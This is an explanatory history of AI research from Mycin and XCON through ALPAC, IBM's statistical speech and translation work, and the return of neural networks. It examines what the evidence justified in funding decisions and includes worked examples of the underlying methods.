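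The result looks like a probability, but the formula ignores how common a disease is. Suppose one symptom alone would make a disease 60% likely, another alone would make it 40% likely, and the symptoms are independent both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. For a patient with both symptoms, Mycin's formula gives 0.76 however common the disease is. Multiplying odds, as in the spam filter, gives a probability of 90% if 10% of patients have the disease and 99% if only 1% do, because a symptom must be stronger evidence to make a rarer disease 60% likely.

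*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another account by Mycin's builders, lists further problems. Many weak rules push the total toward 1 very quickly. Ten rules with factors of only 0.2 give 0.89, even if all ten rest on much the same evidence. The total also depends on how the rules are written. A single rule that draws a conclusion with factor 0.5 from any of three findings gives 0.5 when all three are present, but three separate rules, one for each finding, give 0.875.

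Mycin's builders knew about most of this by 1976, when Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital published a formal analysis, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. The builders considered a version that used base rates but never built it, partly because specialists would have had to supply at least two numbers for each rule, and partly because the existing version seemed to give good advice. Mycin only had to find a group of likely bacteria and choose drugs to cover them. Its builders conceded that the formula might have failed if they had needed the single most likely one.

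### A good test result and no patients

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN’s Advice*, tested whether Mycin's advice was good. A doctor who did not know how Mycin worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. Mycin, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each recommended a treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, put all ten recommendations for each case into the same format and shuffled them.

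Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated every recommendation, without knowing that one came from a computer. They counted a treatment as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Source of the treatment | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases with a majority of acceptable ratings, out of 10 | Cases in which it missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
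| Mycin | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

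The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Mycin beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, too few on ten cases to show that it was better, but the test supports the claim that Mycin chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did. The design was careful for its time, and an earlier study without blinding had been hard to interpret. The new study did not test whether Mycin would help a doctor at the bedside, since someone had already examined the patients and written up the findings.

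No hospital ever used Mycin routinely. Its builders planned a trial on the wards but never ran it, and they stopped active work in 1978, before these results appeared. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that most doctors seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. A doctor who wanted Mycin's advice would have had to find a free terminal and type in answers, many of them laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or more. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving, and it was hard to get money to extend a program that already worked well. Within five years, new antibiotics had made many of its rules outdated.

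Most of these obstacles had little to do with rules as a method. The group's next system, Oncocin, helped doctors plan chemotherapy and replaced a form they had been filling in by hand. It took only 5 to 7 minutes of their time, and Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of it in 1981.

### XCON and the boom of the 1980s

XCON was the expert system that persuaded companies to invest. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers. XCON turned each order into a complete set of parts that would work together. Its rules ran forward from the order, so each decision about a part could trigger further rules. The first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

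New products required new rules, so DEC had to maintain XCON for as long as it used it. Haigh reports that 59 technical staff were looking after DEC's internal expert systems by 1989. Even at $200,000 per person, they would have cost less than $12 million a year, so by DEC's own figures the systems still paid for themselves. Few other companies had a task that was both so narrow and so valuable, or could afford a staff of that size.

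This was not yet obvious in the early 1980s. Senator reports that typical estimates of commercial investment were about $1 billion for 1985 alone. New companies sold shells and consulting. Others, including two that grew out of MIT, sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp.

Governments joined in because of Japan, which in 1982 began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason logically and understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain responded to the Japanese project with the Alvey program, ending its decade of caution about AI.

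In the United States, DARPA started the Strategic Computing program in 1983. Its planners assumed that expert systems, language programs and computer vision needed only better hardware to be ready for large-scale use. They chose a self-driving military vehicle as one of the main tests.

Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott who designed XCON) doubted that any of this would last. At the main American AI conference in 1984, he asked the audience to imagine that within five years the vehicles, the Fifth Generation and every startup had failed. In his scenario, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". He said some people were already calling this possibility the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

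### How the market collapsed

Much of this happened when predicted. DARPA gave up the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money toward high-performance numerical machines, partly because of budget cuts. Speech recognition, another part of its Strategic Computing program, had gone well. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without the commercial dominance that Feigenbaum had predicted. Companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations for much less than a Lisp machine, and customers switched. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999.

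Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. University and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes of each, and startups with close ties to universities sold both technologies. Relational databases became standard in almost every large company, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Expert systems were supposed to save companies the cost of experts, but most companies that bought the software found that they had to hire scarce and expensive new experts to maintain it.

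Senator's explanation for the failure of the shell companies points to another difference between shells and databases. Most of the cost of an expert system was in collecting and writing down the knowledge, and an empty shell did little to reduce it. Companies that bought a database already had customer lists and accounts to put in it, but most of what their specialists knew was not written down, and much of it kept changing.

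### Learned rules and sound probabilities

One way to reduce the expense of writing rules was to have a computer learn them from examples. From the late 1970s, the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion.

Suppose ID3 is given eight emails, four of them spam. It measures uncertainty in bits, so a group that is half spam has 1 bit and a group of only one kind has 0. The word "prize" appears in three of the spam messages and in no ordinary ones. Splitting the emails by that word produces a group of three with no uncertainty and a group of five, one of them spam, with 0.72 bits. The average uncertainty, weighted by group size, is 0.45 bits. If "meeting" appears in one spam message and two ordinary ones, splitting by that word leaves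 an average of 0.95 bits. ID3 therefore splits by "prize" first, then repeats the process within the group of five. A person still has to supply labeled examples and decide which features to record, but no specialist has to explain how to make the decision.

From the mid-1980s, Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks to deal with the problem that certainty factors had left open. He described them in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Earlier researchers had avoided full probability theory partly because it seemed to need too many numbers. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient have more than a million combinations, and each needs its own probability. In a Bayesian network, someone draws an arrow from each fact to the facts that depend directly on it and supplies probabilities only for these direct links. If no fact depends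 directly on more than three others, 160 numbers are enough.

The arrows also prevent a network from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have an infection, and that 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others have a fever. A patient with a fever then has a 50% chance of being infected. Suppose also that fever speeds up the pulse, and that infection affects the pulse only through fever. Once a doctor knows about the fever, a fast pulse is no further evidence of infection, so the network keeps the probability at 50%. Mycin's formula would have raised its certainty score for infection if one rule mentioned fever and another mentioned pulse.

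Edward Shortliffe, who had developed certainty factors for Mycin, came to much the same view of their weaknesses. Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that Bayesian networks, which they call belief networks, overcome many of those limitations. Pearl had replaced arithmetic that its inventors had never fully trusted, but he had kept the part of an expert system that people could inspect. A specialist could still decide where the arrows in the network went.

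### Cyc, the program that nobody stopped

Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. He thought the remedy was to write down far more knowledge. In the early 1980s he began Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industrial consortium set up to compete with Japan. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc was then supposed to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

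This did not happen, and Haigh suggests one reason may be that nobody could make such a large knowledge base consistent. Cyc continued anyway. A private company took it over in 1994, as the consortium began to fall apart, and kept developing and licensing it. Cyc eventually had 30 million rules, but that count doesn't measure what it could do.

Lenat's estimate could have provided the time limit that Feyerabend said Lakatos's standard needed. A funder might have agreed to pay for 2,000 person-years of work, tested whether Cyc could then learn from a newspaper, and stopped if it could not. The company's survival shows that some customers found Cyc worth paying for, a much weaker result than Lenat set out to achieve.

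### What justified stopping

Brittleness and maintenance cost were evidence about the method itself. Senator describes how expert systems became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, with no common sense to fall back on and no ability to learn. Engineers could add a rule after each failure, but this mostly dealt with cases they had already seen and left another rule to maintain. By the late 1980s, these problems were a good reason to stop expecting general intelligence from ever larger collections of hand-written rules, and to avoid building expert systems for fields where knowledge changed faster than a company could afford to update the rules.

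Giving up rules altogether was poorly justified. XCON saved DEC large sums on a narrow task, and DEC was right to keep it. Rules also survived elsewhere under other names. Oracle and its competitors built rule processing into their databases, and in the 1990s companies used the same idea under the name "business logic".

The failure of the Lisp machine companies was a reason to buy different computers, but it had almost no bearing on whether expert systems worked, because the software could run on the cheaper workstations that replaced Lisp machines. DARPA's retreat is harder to interpret, because its budget was shrinking and a self-driving vehicle tested computer vision at least as much as rule-based reasoning. The fate of the shell companies was more informative because it showed where the main cost of expert systems lay.

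Investors and funding agencies reacted to all of these events at once, and grants became harder to get across AI. Pearl's book came out in 1988, just as this was happening. On the technical evidence alone, a funder that year would have had equally good reason to cut spending on larger rule bases and to spend more on learning and probability.

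## Machine translation and speech: stopped by review, restarted by measurement, 1966 to 2005

A group at IBM brought probability back into AI before Pearl did. It had been using probability since the 1970s to turn speech into text, and in 1987 it started on translation. Both subjects had a poor reputation with American funders, and John Pierce had done a lot to create it. Pierce was a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories who had supervised the team that invented the transistor. He chaired a review of machine translation that came out in 1966, and in 1969 he attacked speech recognition in a letter to a journal.

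### What machine translation cost

In the 1950s, US agencies began funding programs that would translate Soviet science into English with dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. In 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had once worked on machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes both as disillusioned with it by then, though Hirst (2013) notes that Hays later claimed to have dissented from the committee's report.

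ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) begins with the demand for translation, which the committee thought the government was already meeting. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that sent work to specialists at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation. By ALPAC's count, it had also spent $20 million over ten years on machine translation research. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, because much of the military money probably went to computer equipment.

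The committee then estimated what it would cost to supply 50 analysts with 11 million words of translated Russian a year:

| Method | Quality, as ALPAC rated it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine output corrected by an editor | Fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators using computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
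| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Uncorrected machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |

Corrected machine output therefore lost to a baseline. It cost two-thirds more than the cheapest human translation and was no better.

Uncorrected output was cheap to produce but slow to read, so ALPAC calculated how many readers it would take to cancel the saving. For 1,000 Russian words, the Joint Publications Research Service charged $21.60 and the machine cost $7.63, a difference of $13.97. The committee assumed that 1,000 words took 0.08 hours to read in a human translation and 0.16 hours in a machine one, and that an hour of a reader's time cost $10. Each reader then wasted 80 cents, and with *N* readers the saving was

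$13.97 − $0.80 × *N*

The machine was cheaper for up to 17 readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations.

The doubled reading time is the weakest number in this calculation. It came from an experiment in which people read and rated single sentences. In another study that ALPAC cited, people tested on translated documents were only 21% slower with uncorrected output. On that figure, the machine stays cheaper up to at least 65 readers, which is still far fewer than 175. Readers of the uncorrected output also scored 29% lower on comprehension in physics and 25% lower in the earth sciences.

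### What machine translation was like to read

ALPAC had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so one of its members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll, devised one. He took 144 sentences from a Russian book about machines and thought, and used three human and three machine translations of each. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated how intelligible each sentence was from 1 to 9, and no student saw two versions of the same sentence. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could work out the general idea "only after considerable study". Eighteen people who could read Russian ranked the translations similarly.

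The report also printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. The Russian word *luk* can mean an onion or a bow, and two of the systems listed "onion/bow" among the plants that had flown. Another translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Next to these ALPAC put much smoother sentences from a 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University. Hutchins calls the comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program could handle only a small set of chosen sentences. But ALPAC was making nearly the same point, that demonstrations on selected text had been "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins's stronger objection is that two of the four systems were unfinished prototypes and the report does not mention this.

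ALPAC also presented its evidence on editing selectively. It had translators correct a machine translation and compare the work with translating from scratch. Eight found correcting harder, eight found it easier and six saw little difference. Yet the main text of the report devotes most of its discussion of editing to one scientist who had found it a waste of time.

### What the committee recommended and what happened

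ALPAC concluded that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It still wanted the National Science Foundation to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, and to judge it without reference to practical translation. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for this, at four or five centers. ALPAC also wanted practical work on faster and cheaper translation, such as the glossaries in the table. In a West German test, translators without such a glossary needed 66% more time on average.

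Pierce wrote his budget for linguistics after the report was finished, for fear that readers would otherwise cut funding for linguistics along with translation. Readers mostly remembered the criticism. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, and researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in it. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give the subject "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower".

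As with *Perceptrons*, some of the decline came before the report. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Two other projects continued after it, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

### Pierce's letter on speech

Pierce's two-page letter "Whither Speech Recognition?" appeared in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1969. Its abstract, as quoted in lecture slides from the IEEE (2021), reads: "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous."

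Pierce argued that people hear much less than they think they do. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which takes its title from Pierce's letter, retells his example of a conversation on a noisy train. Native speakers guess most of the words, so they can follow it when a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce inferred that a general speech recognizer would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

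Pierce also objected to the field's methods. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) points out that he distrusted its test scores as well as its demonstrations. A program might get 95% of words right with a small vocabulary and a few speakers, but do far worse when conditions changed. He also thought matching patterns of sound was closer to "artful deception" than to science.

Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it some years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Pierce was right about the test scores and right that listeners guess, but he gave no evidence that a machine had to guess the way a person does.

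### A target met and a program closed

In 1971 ARPA started a five-year program in speech understanding anyway. One of the people behind it was J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 had expected significant speech recognition by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. This time the agency set numbers. By 1976 a system had to:

- accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar;
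- misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences;
- use no more than about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre built as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, met all of these. Klatt (1977), in *Review of the ARPA Speech Understanding Project*, reports that it understood 95% of test sentences, using a 1,011-word vocabulary and about 28 million instructions per second of speech. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that he arrived at the design by comparing two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems. He stored every sentence the grammar allowed as a path through one large network. As the sound came in, Harpy kept only the few paths that fitted best so far.

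DARPA, as the agency was called by then, turned down the researchers' proposal for a second program. Harpy could answer only questions about a collection of documents, phrased in a fixed set of sentence patterns. Its grammar allowed an average of 33 possible next words at any point in a sentence. A competing system from Bolt Beranek and Newman allowed about 195, and understood only 44% of the sentences it was given. Harpy was also slow, taking about a minute to process each second of speech on an ordinary research computer of the time, which ran fewer than half a million instructions per second.

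Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech group and attended the program's meetings, thought even the average of 33 was misleading. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) says that IBM introduced perplexity to replace it as a measure of difficulty. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next words that would make the choice as hard as it really is. If a grammar allows 33 words but one of them comes up nearly every time, the perplexity is close to 1. Jelinek gives the ARPA language a perplexity of 2, against 7 for an artificial language that IBM was using. His figure may be wrong, since the sample sentences he prints seem to come from a later program, but his objection to the average is sound.

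DARPA had specified the size of the vocabulary but let each contractor choose its own subject and grammar. Contractors could therefore meet the target by choosing an easy language, and nobody could compare their scores. This gave DARPA good reason not to fund a larger Harpy. It had much less reason to stop work on speech for most of a decade, especially since Harpy drew a good deal on Dragon, a system by another Carnegie Mellon student, James Baker, that used the same kind of statistics as IBM.

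### Guessing words by counting them

According to Jelinek, IBM feared that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. It worked on speech recognition because the task was likely to use a lot of computing. Jelinek took over the speech group in 1972.

Jelinek's training was in information theory, which deals with recovering a message after noise has distorted it. He treated speech in this way. The speaker has a sentence *W* in mind, and the computer receives only the sound *A*. It should choose the sentence that maximizes

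P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability of the sound if the speaker meant to say a given sentence, and the second is the probability that anyone would say that sentence.

For the first factor, IBM used hidden Markov models. Such a model moves through a series of hidden states, each of which produces observable outputs with certain probabilities. A simple model of the word "no" could have one state for *n* and one for *o*, with only two kinds of sound, a hum and a vowel. The *n* state produces a hum 90% of the time, and the *o* state produces a vowel 90% of the time. At each step in *n*, the model has a 50% chance of moving to *o*, where it stays.

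Suppose the computer receives the sounds hum, hum, vowel. If the states were *n*, *n*, *o*, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.18. If they were *n*, *o*, *o*, it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.04. The probability of the sounds given the word is the sum, 0.22, which the computer can compare with the figure for "know-how" or any other candidate. IBM's real models used 200 kinds of sound and took a step every hundredth of a second. The computer estimated the probabilities from recordings, so nobody had to mark where each *n* ended.

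The second factor replaced Pierce's native speaker. Stan Petrick, a linguist in Jelinek's group, offered to "just make a little grammar" of English, but he never did. The group instead counted trigrams, or sequences of three words. If a collection of text contains "I am" 1,000 times and "I am hungry" 5 times, the model gives "hungry" a probability of 0.5% after "I am". Many valid trigrams never occur in the collection, and a probability of zero would make them impossible to recognize. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words, so that every word in the vocabulary had a probability above zero.

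This required a great deal of text. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM found much of it in 100 million words of legal documents that it had made machine-readable while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but the speaker had to train it first and pause after every word. Jelinek remembers the system keeping up with the speaker, but according to the magazine, a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. Jelinek used to joke that his systems improved every time he fired a linguist, but by his own account, the three linguists lent to him went back to their old department.

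### The same formula for French

In 1987 Jelinek's colleagues applied the formula to translation in a system they called Candide. To translate a French sentence *f*, Candide looked for the English sentence *e* that maximizes

P(*e*) × P(*f*|*e*)

This treats the French as a distorted version of an English original. It may seem the wrong way round, but it divides the work usefully. Here are three candidates for "J'ai faim", with invented probabilities:

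| English candidate | P(*e*): how often people write it | P(*f* given *e*): how likely it is to become "J'ai faim" | Product, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am hungry | 1 in a million | 0.004 | 4 |
| I have hunger | 1 in 100 million | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| I am tired | 2 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.002 |

"I have hunger" is the closest word-for-word match to the French, but hardly anyone writes it. "I am tired" is the most common of the three but means something else. The system chooses "I am hungry" because it matches the French reasonably well and is reasonably common in English. The translation model can be fairly crude because the English model filters out most of its bad English, and the English model can be trained on any English text, translated or not.

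Candide learned its translation probabilities without a dictionary, from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Suppose it has only two pairs of phrases, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. At first it treats every pairing of words within a phrase as equally likely. After one round of counting, "house" has a 50% chance of becoming *la* and a 50% chance of becoming *maison*. But *la* also appears with "the" in the other pair, so in the next round "the" can account for more of the *la*s. The chance that "house" becomes *maison* rises to 57%, and keeps rising with each round. The full system also learned how many French words an English word tends to produce and where they go in the sentence.

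When the group submitted its first results to a major conference in 1988, a reviewer replied that researchers had recognized the statistical approach as a mistake by 1950, and that "The crude force of computers is not science." The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested the approach in 1949, but no one then had the text or the computers to try it.

### Funding on condition of a test

DARPA resumed funding speech recognition in the mid-1980s, using an approach associated with program manager Charles Wayne. Contractors worked on the same task and trained their systems on the same data. DARPA fixed the scoring rule in advance, and the National Bureau of Standards regularly tested every system on recordings that none of the contractors had heard. Afterwards everyone met and explained what they had done.

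The main score was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "show all ships in port" and the computer writes "show tall ships import", two words are wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%. One of the first shared tasks consisted of questions about Navy ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The vocabulary was no larger than Harpy's, but systems could now be ranked by their error rates. Later tasks used newspaper text, broadcasts and telephone conversations.

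Mark Liberman, a linguist who worked with the program, has described this design as protection against the "glamor" and "deceit" that Pierce had complained of. He also recalls that some researchers felt they were back in first grade, and that skeptics said no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline. The tests gave the agency's managers a way to argue for funding if they could show an improvement of a few percent every year, even though a gain that small makes a poor demonstration.

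In 1992 and 1993 the agency put Candide through tests of this kind, along with Systran, a commercial program whose rules went back to the Georgetown project. Judges scored translations from French for fluency, meaning how well they read as English, and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original's content they conveyed. Berger and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, give the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

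| System | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |

Candide's translations were in better English than Systran's but lost more of the meaning, so someone who needed translations in 1993 could reasonably have bought Systran. Systran, however, had been in development for more than twenty years and Candide for about six, and Candide had closed a third of the gap in adequacy in one year. By Laudan's test, which compares rates of progress, Candide was the better program to pursue, although two years is a short period for judging a trend.

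Robert Mercer and Peter Brown, who led IBM's work on statistical translation, left in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and the approach made little progress until other groups rebuilt IBM's methods around 2000. In 2002 IBM researchers published BLEU, an automatic score that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations of the same text. With BLEU, groups could test a change overnight without paying judges. In 2005 a statistical system from Google came first in the US government's translation tests for both Arabic and Chinese.

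BLEU had a bias, however. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared Systran, a rule-based system, with two statistical systems and found that BLEU rated Systran much lower than human judges did. Systran often chose good words that did not match the human reference translation. A funder who relied on BLEU alone would have underrated it.

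### The Penn Treebank

Shared tests required shared data, which DARPA also helped pay for. Jelinek visited the agency in 1987 to ask for a large public collection of American text. His request eventually led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which still distributes language data to researchers.

At the same university, Mitch Marcus led work on the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than four million words. People marked the part of speech of every word and, for much of the text, the sentence structure. In "She ate the pizza with a fork", an annotator connects "with a fork" to "ate", while in "She ate the pizza with olives", the annotator connects "with olives" to "pizza". Parsers, which are programs that work out sentence structure, could learn from the Treebank how often each pattern occurs. Researchers could then compare parsers on the same unseen sentences.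 IBM's statistical parser SPATTER scored about 84% on the standard test in 1995, and the best parser ten years later scored about 91%.

The Treebank still needed linguists, who had to decide what counted as the right structure and write long instructions for the annotators. Their knowledge now went into labeled examples instead of rules.

### How fast researchers moved

*Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) measured the change in the papers of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It used a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "probability", "model" and "estimate", and calculates how much of each paper belongs to each group. Probabilistic methods began to rise in 1988. Work on meaning and understanding, a central subject of the symbolic period, fell sharply between 1978 and 2001. Statistical parsing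 was mainstream by about 1992, according to Communications of the ACM.

Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, tracked authors rather than words. They identified 1989 to 1994 as a distinct period when government-sponsored tests brought new people into the field and linked the older topics to the probabilistic ones. They also found that more authors stayed in the field during those years. This supports the view that the tests changed what people worked on, but it can't separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the money that came with them.

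Some established researchers also switched to statistical methods. Eugene Charniak, who had spent his early career on symbolic methods, built several of the best statistical parsers. Brown University (2011) reported that when he received a lifetime award that year, he said that he and many others had taken a "false track" in basing the subject on logic.

Church, who took part in the change, attributes its speed partly to funding. Grants were scarce after the collapse of expert systems, and funders liked a method whose proponents promised modest results and delivered them. Researchers also had far more text to work with. A collection of one million words seemed large in the early 1980s, but by 1993 some laboratories had hundreds of millions.

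### Prediction without explanation

Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the period, had rejected the statistical approach long before. In 1969 he wrote that "the notion 'probability of a sentence' is an entirely useless one" (quoted in Ney, 2012, *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*). His best-known argument, from 1957, was that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English. A model based on counting should therefore treat them alike, yet any speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. Fernando Pereira answered this in 2000 with a statistical model that grouped words appearing in similar contexts. After training on newspaper text, the model gave the first sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the reversed one.

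Chomsky also had a wider objection that did not depend on that example. In later interviews he compared statistical language research to filming the view from a window and having a computer use the film to predict what will happen next. The predictions might be better than a physicist's, but nobody would have learned any physics. Peter Norvig of Google replied in 2011 that a trained model also describes facts about a language, including many that grammars leave out, and that science has always included careful description.

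Chomsky is right that a table of trigrams does not explain why people speak as they do. This matters to a funder who is paying for linguistics. It matters much less to one who wants a translation, and DARPA wanted translations. (Whether neural networks can learn grammar is a later form of the same dispute.)

Church's criticism came from inside the statistical camp. He wrote that he and his colleagues had only wanted "a seat at the table" but had ended up leaving little room for anyone else. Students no longer learned why Chomsky and Pierce had objected. A trigram model, for example, cannot connect a verb to a subject ten words earlier. Church thought his generation had been picking "low hanging fruit" and that the next would have to face the problems it had avoided. Hovy complained similarly in *Where next?* that the field had produced "code monkeys" who could say how to do something but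 not why it mattered.

Church himself noted that engineers who tried to handle rare connections between distant words usually broke more sentences than they fixed. He also proposed that the field swings between rules and data about every twenty years, but one of his reviewers pointed out that the pattern does not fit the 1930s, and it has not fitted the years since 2011 well either. Church was right that trigrams were weak, but he expected translation systems to use increasingly rich linguistic representations. The next major improvement in both speech and translation came instead from neural networks trained on still more data.

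### How far ALPAC was wrong

ALPAC was right about the systems of its day. Its comparison with human translators holds even if one replaces its worst assumption, and Carroll's test was careful. A funder in 1966 had good grounds to stop paying for larger versions of those programs. The committee was also right that small demonstrations had misled people, and that serious work on language would need large dictionaries and large collections of text, which IBM's results later depended on.

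The 1966 ALPAC report's forecast also holds up fairly well as a claim about uncorrected translation of general scientific text, which remained poor for decades, including in Europe and Japan, where research continued. The forecast was wrong about usefulness. The US Air Force began using Systran in 1970 because its analysts would accept rough translations of documents they could not otherwise read.

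ALPAC missed this because it measured demand at 1966 prices. It knew of one free translation program that received five times as many requests as it could meet, but dismissed this evidence because it considered demand for anything free "insatiable". Machine translation eventually became nearly free, and people used it for web pages and messages that no one would have paid a person to translate. Hutchins also objects that the committee considered only the American government's needs, almost entirely for translation from Russian.

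The effect of the lost funding is harder to judge. With that money, rule-based research in the 1970s would probably have produced more programs like Systran, and sooner, but probably not Candide, which needed far more computing power and machine-readable text than anyone had in 1966 and came from researchers whom most translation specialists ignored. The larger mistake was neglecting the basic research that ALPAC had asked for, at $3 million a year, and the committee was not solely to blame for that.

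## Neural networks return and lose ground again, 1982 to 2003

The problem that had stopped neural network research in the 1960s, how to train more than one layer, was still open in 1980. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a network that worked as a memory. Given part of a stored pattern, it settled into the whole pattern. It had no hidden units, the units between the input and the output. David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added these in the Boltzmann machine and in 1985 published a rule for training them. Olazaran regards this as the first answer from neural network researchers to the challenge in *Perceptrons*. But training was very slow because the network had to settle into balance over and over. A faster method, backpropagation, appeared the same year.

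### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation computes how much each weight in a layered network contributed to the error, so that a computer can adjust them all. It does not work with threshold units, which hide the effect of small changes to a weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, used units whose output rises smoothly:

output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

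Here *s* is the sum of the weighted inputs plus a bias, a number that replaces the threshold. A sum of 0 gives an output of 0.5, and a sum of 2.2 gives 0.9. The slope of the curve, which measures how much the output changes when the sum changes slightly, is output × (1 − output) and is never more than 0.25.

For example, a tiny spam filter might have one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input is 1 because an email contains "prize", and the correct output is 1, meaning spam. The weight from the input to the hidden unit is 1, the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is 2, and both biases are −1.

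1. **Forward pass.** The hidden unit's sum is 1 × 1 − 1 = 0, so its output is 0.5. The output unit's sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the filter's answer is also 0.5.
2. **Error.** The answer is too low by 0.5. Multiplying this by the output unit's slope, 0.25, gives that unit's error signal, 0.125.
3. **Backward pass.** Nobody has specified a right answer for the hidden unit, but it affects the result only through the output unit. Its error signal is therefore the output unit's signal times the weight between them times its own slope: 0.125 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.0625.
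4. **Update.** Each weight changes by a learning rate, say 0.5, times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from. Both weights rise by about 0.03. The biases change in the same way, as if they were weights from a unit that is always on.

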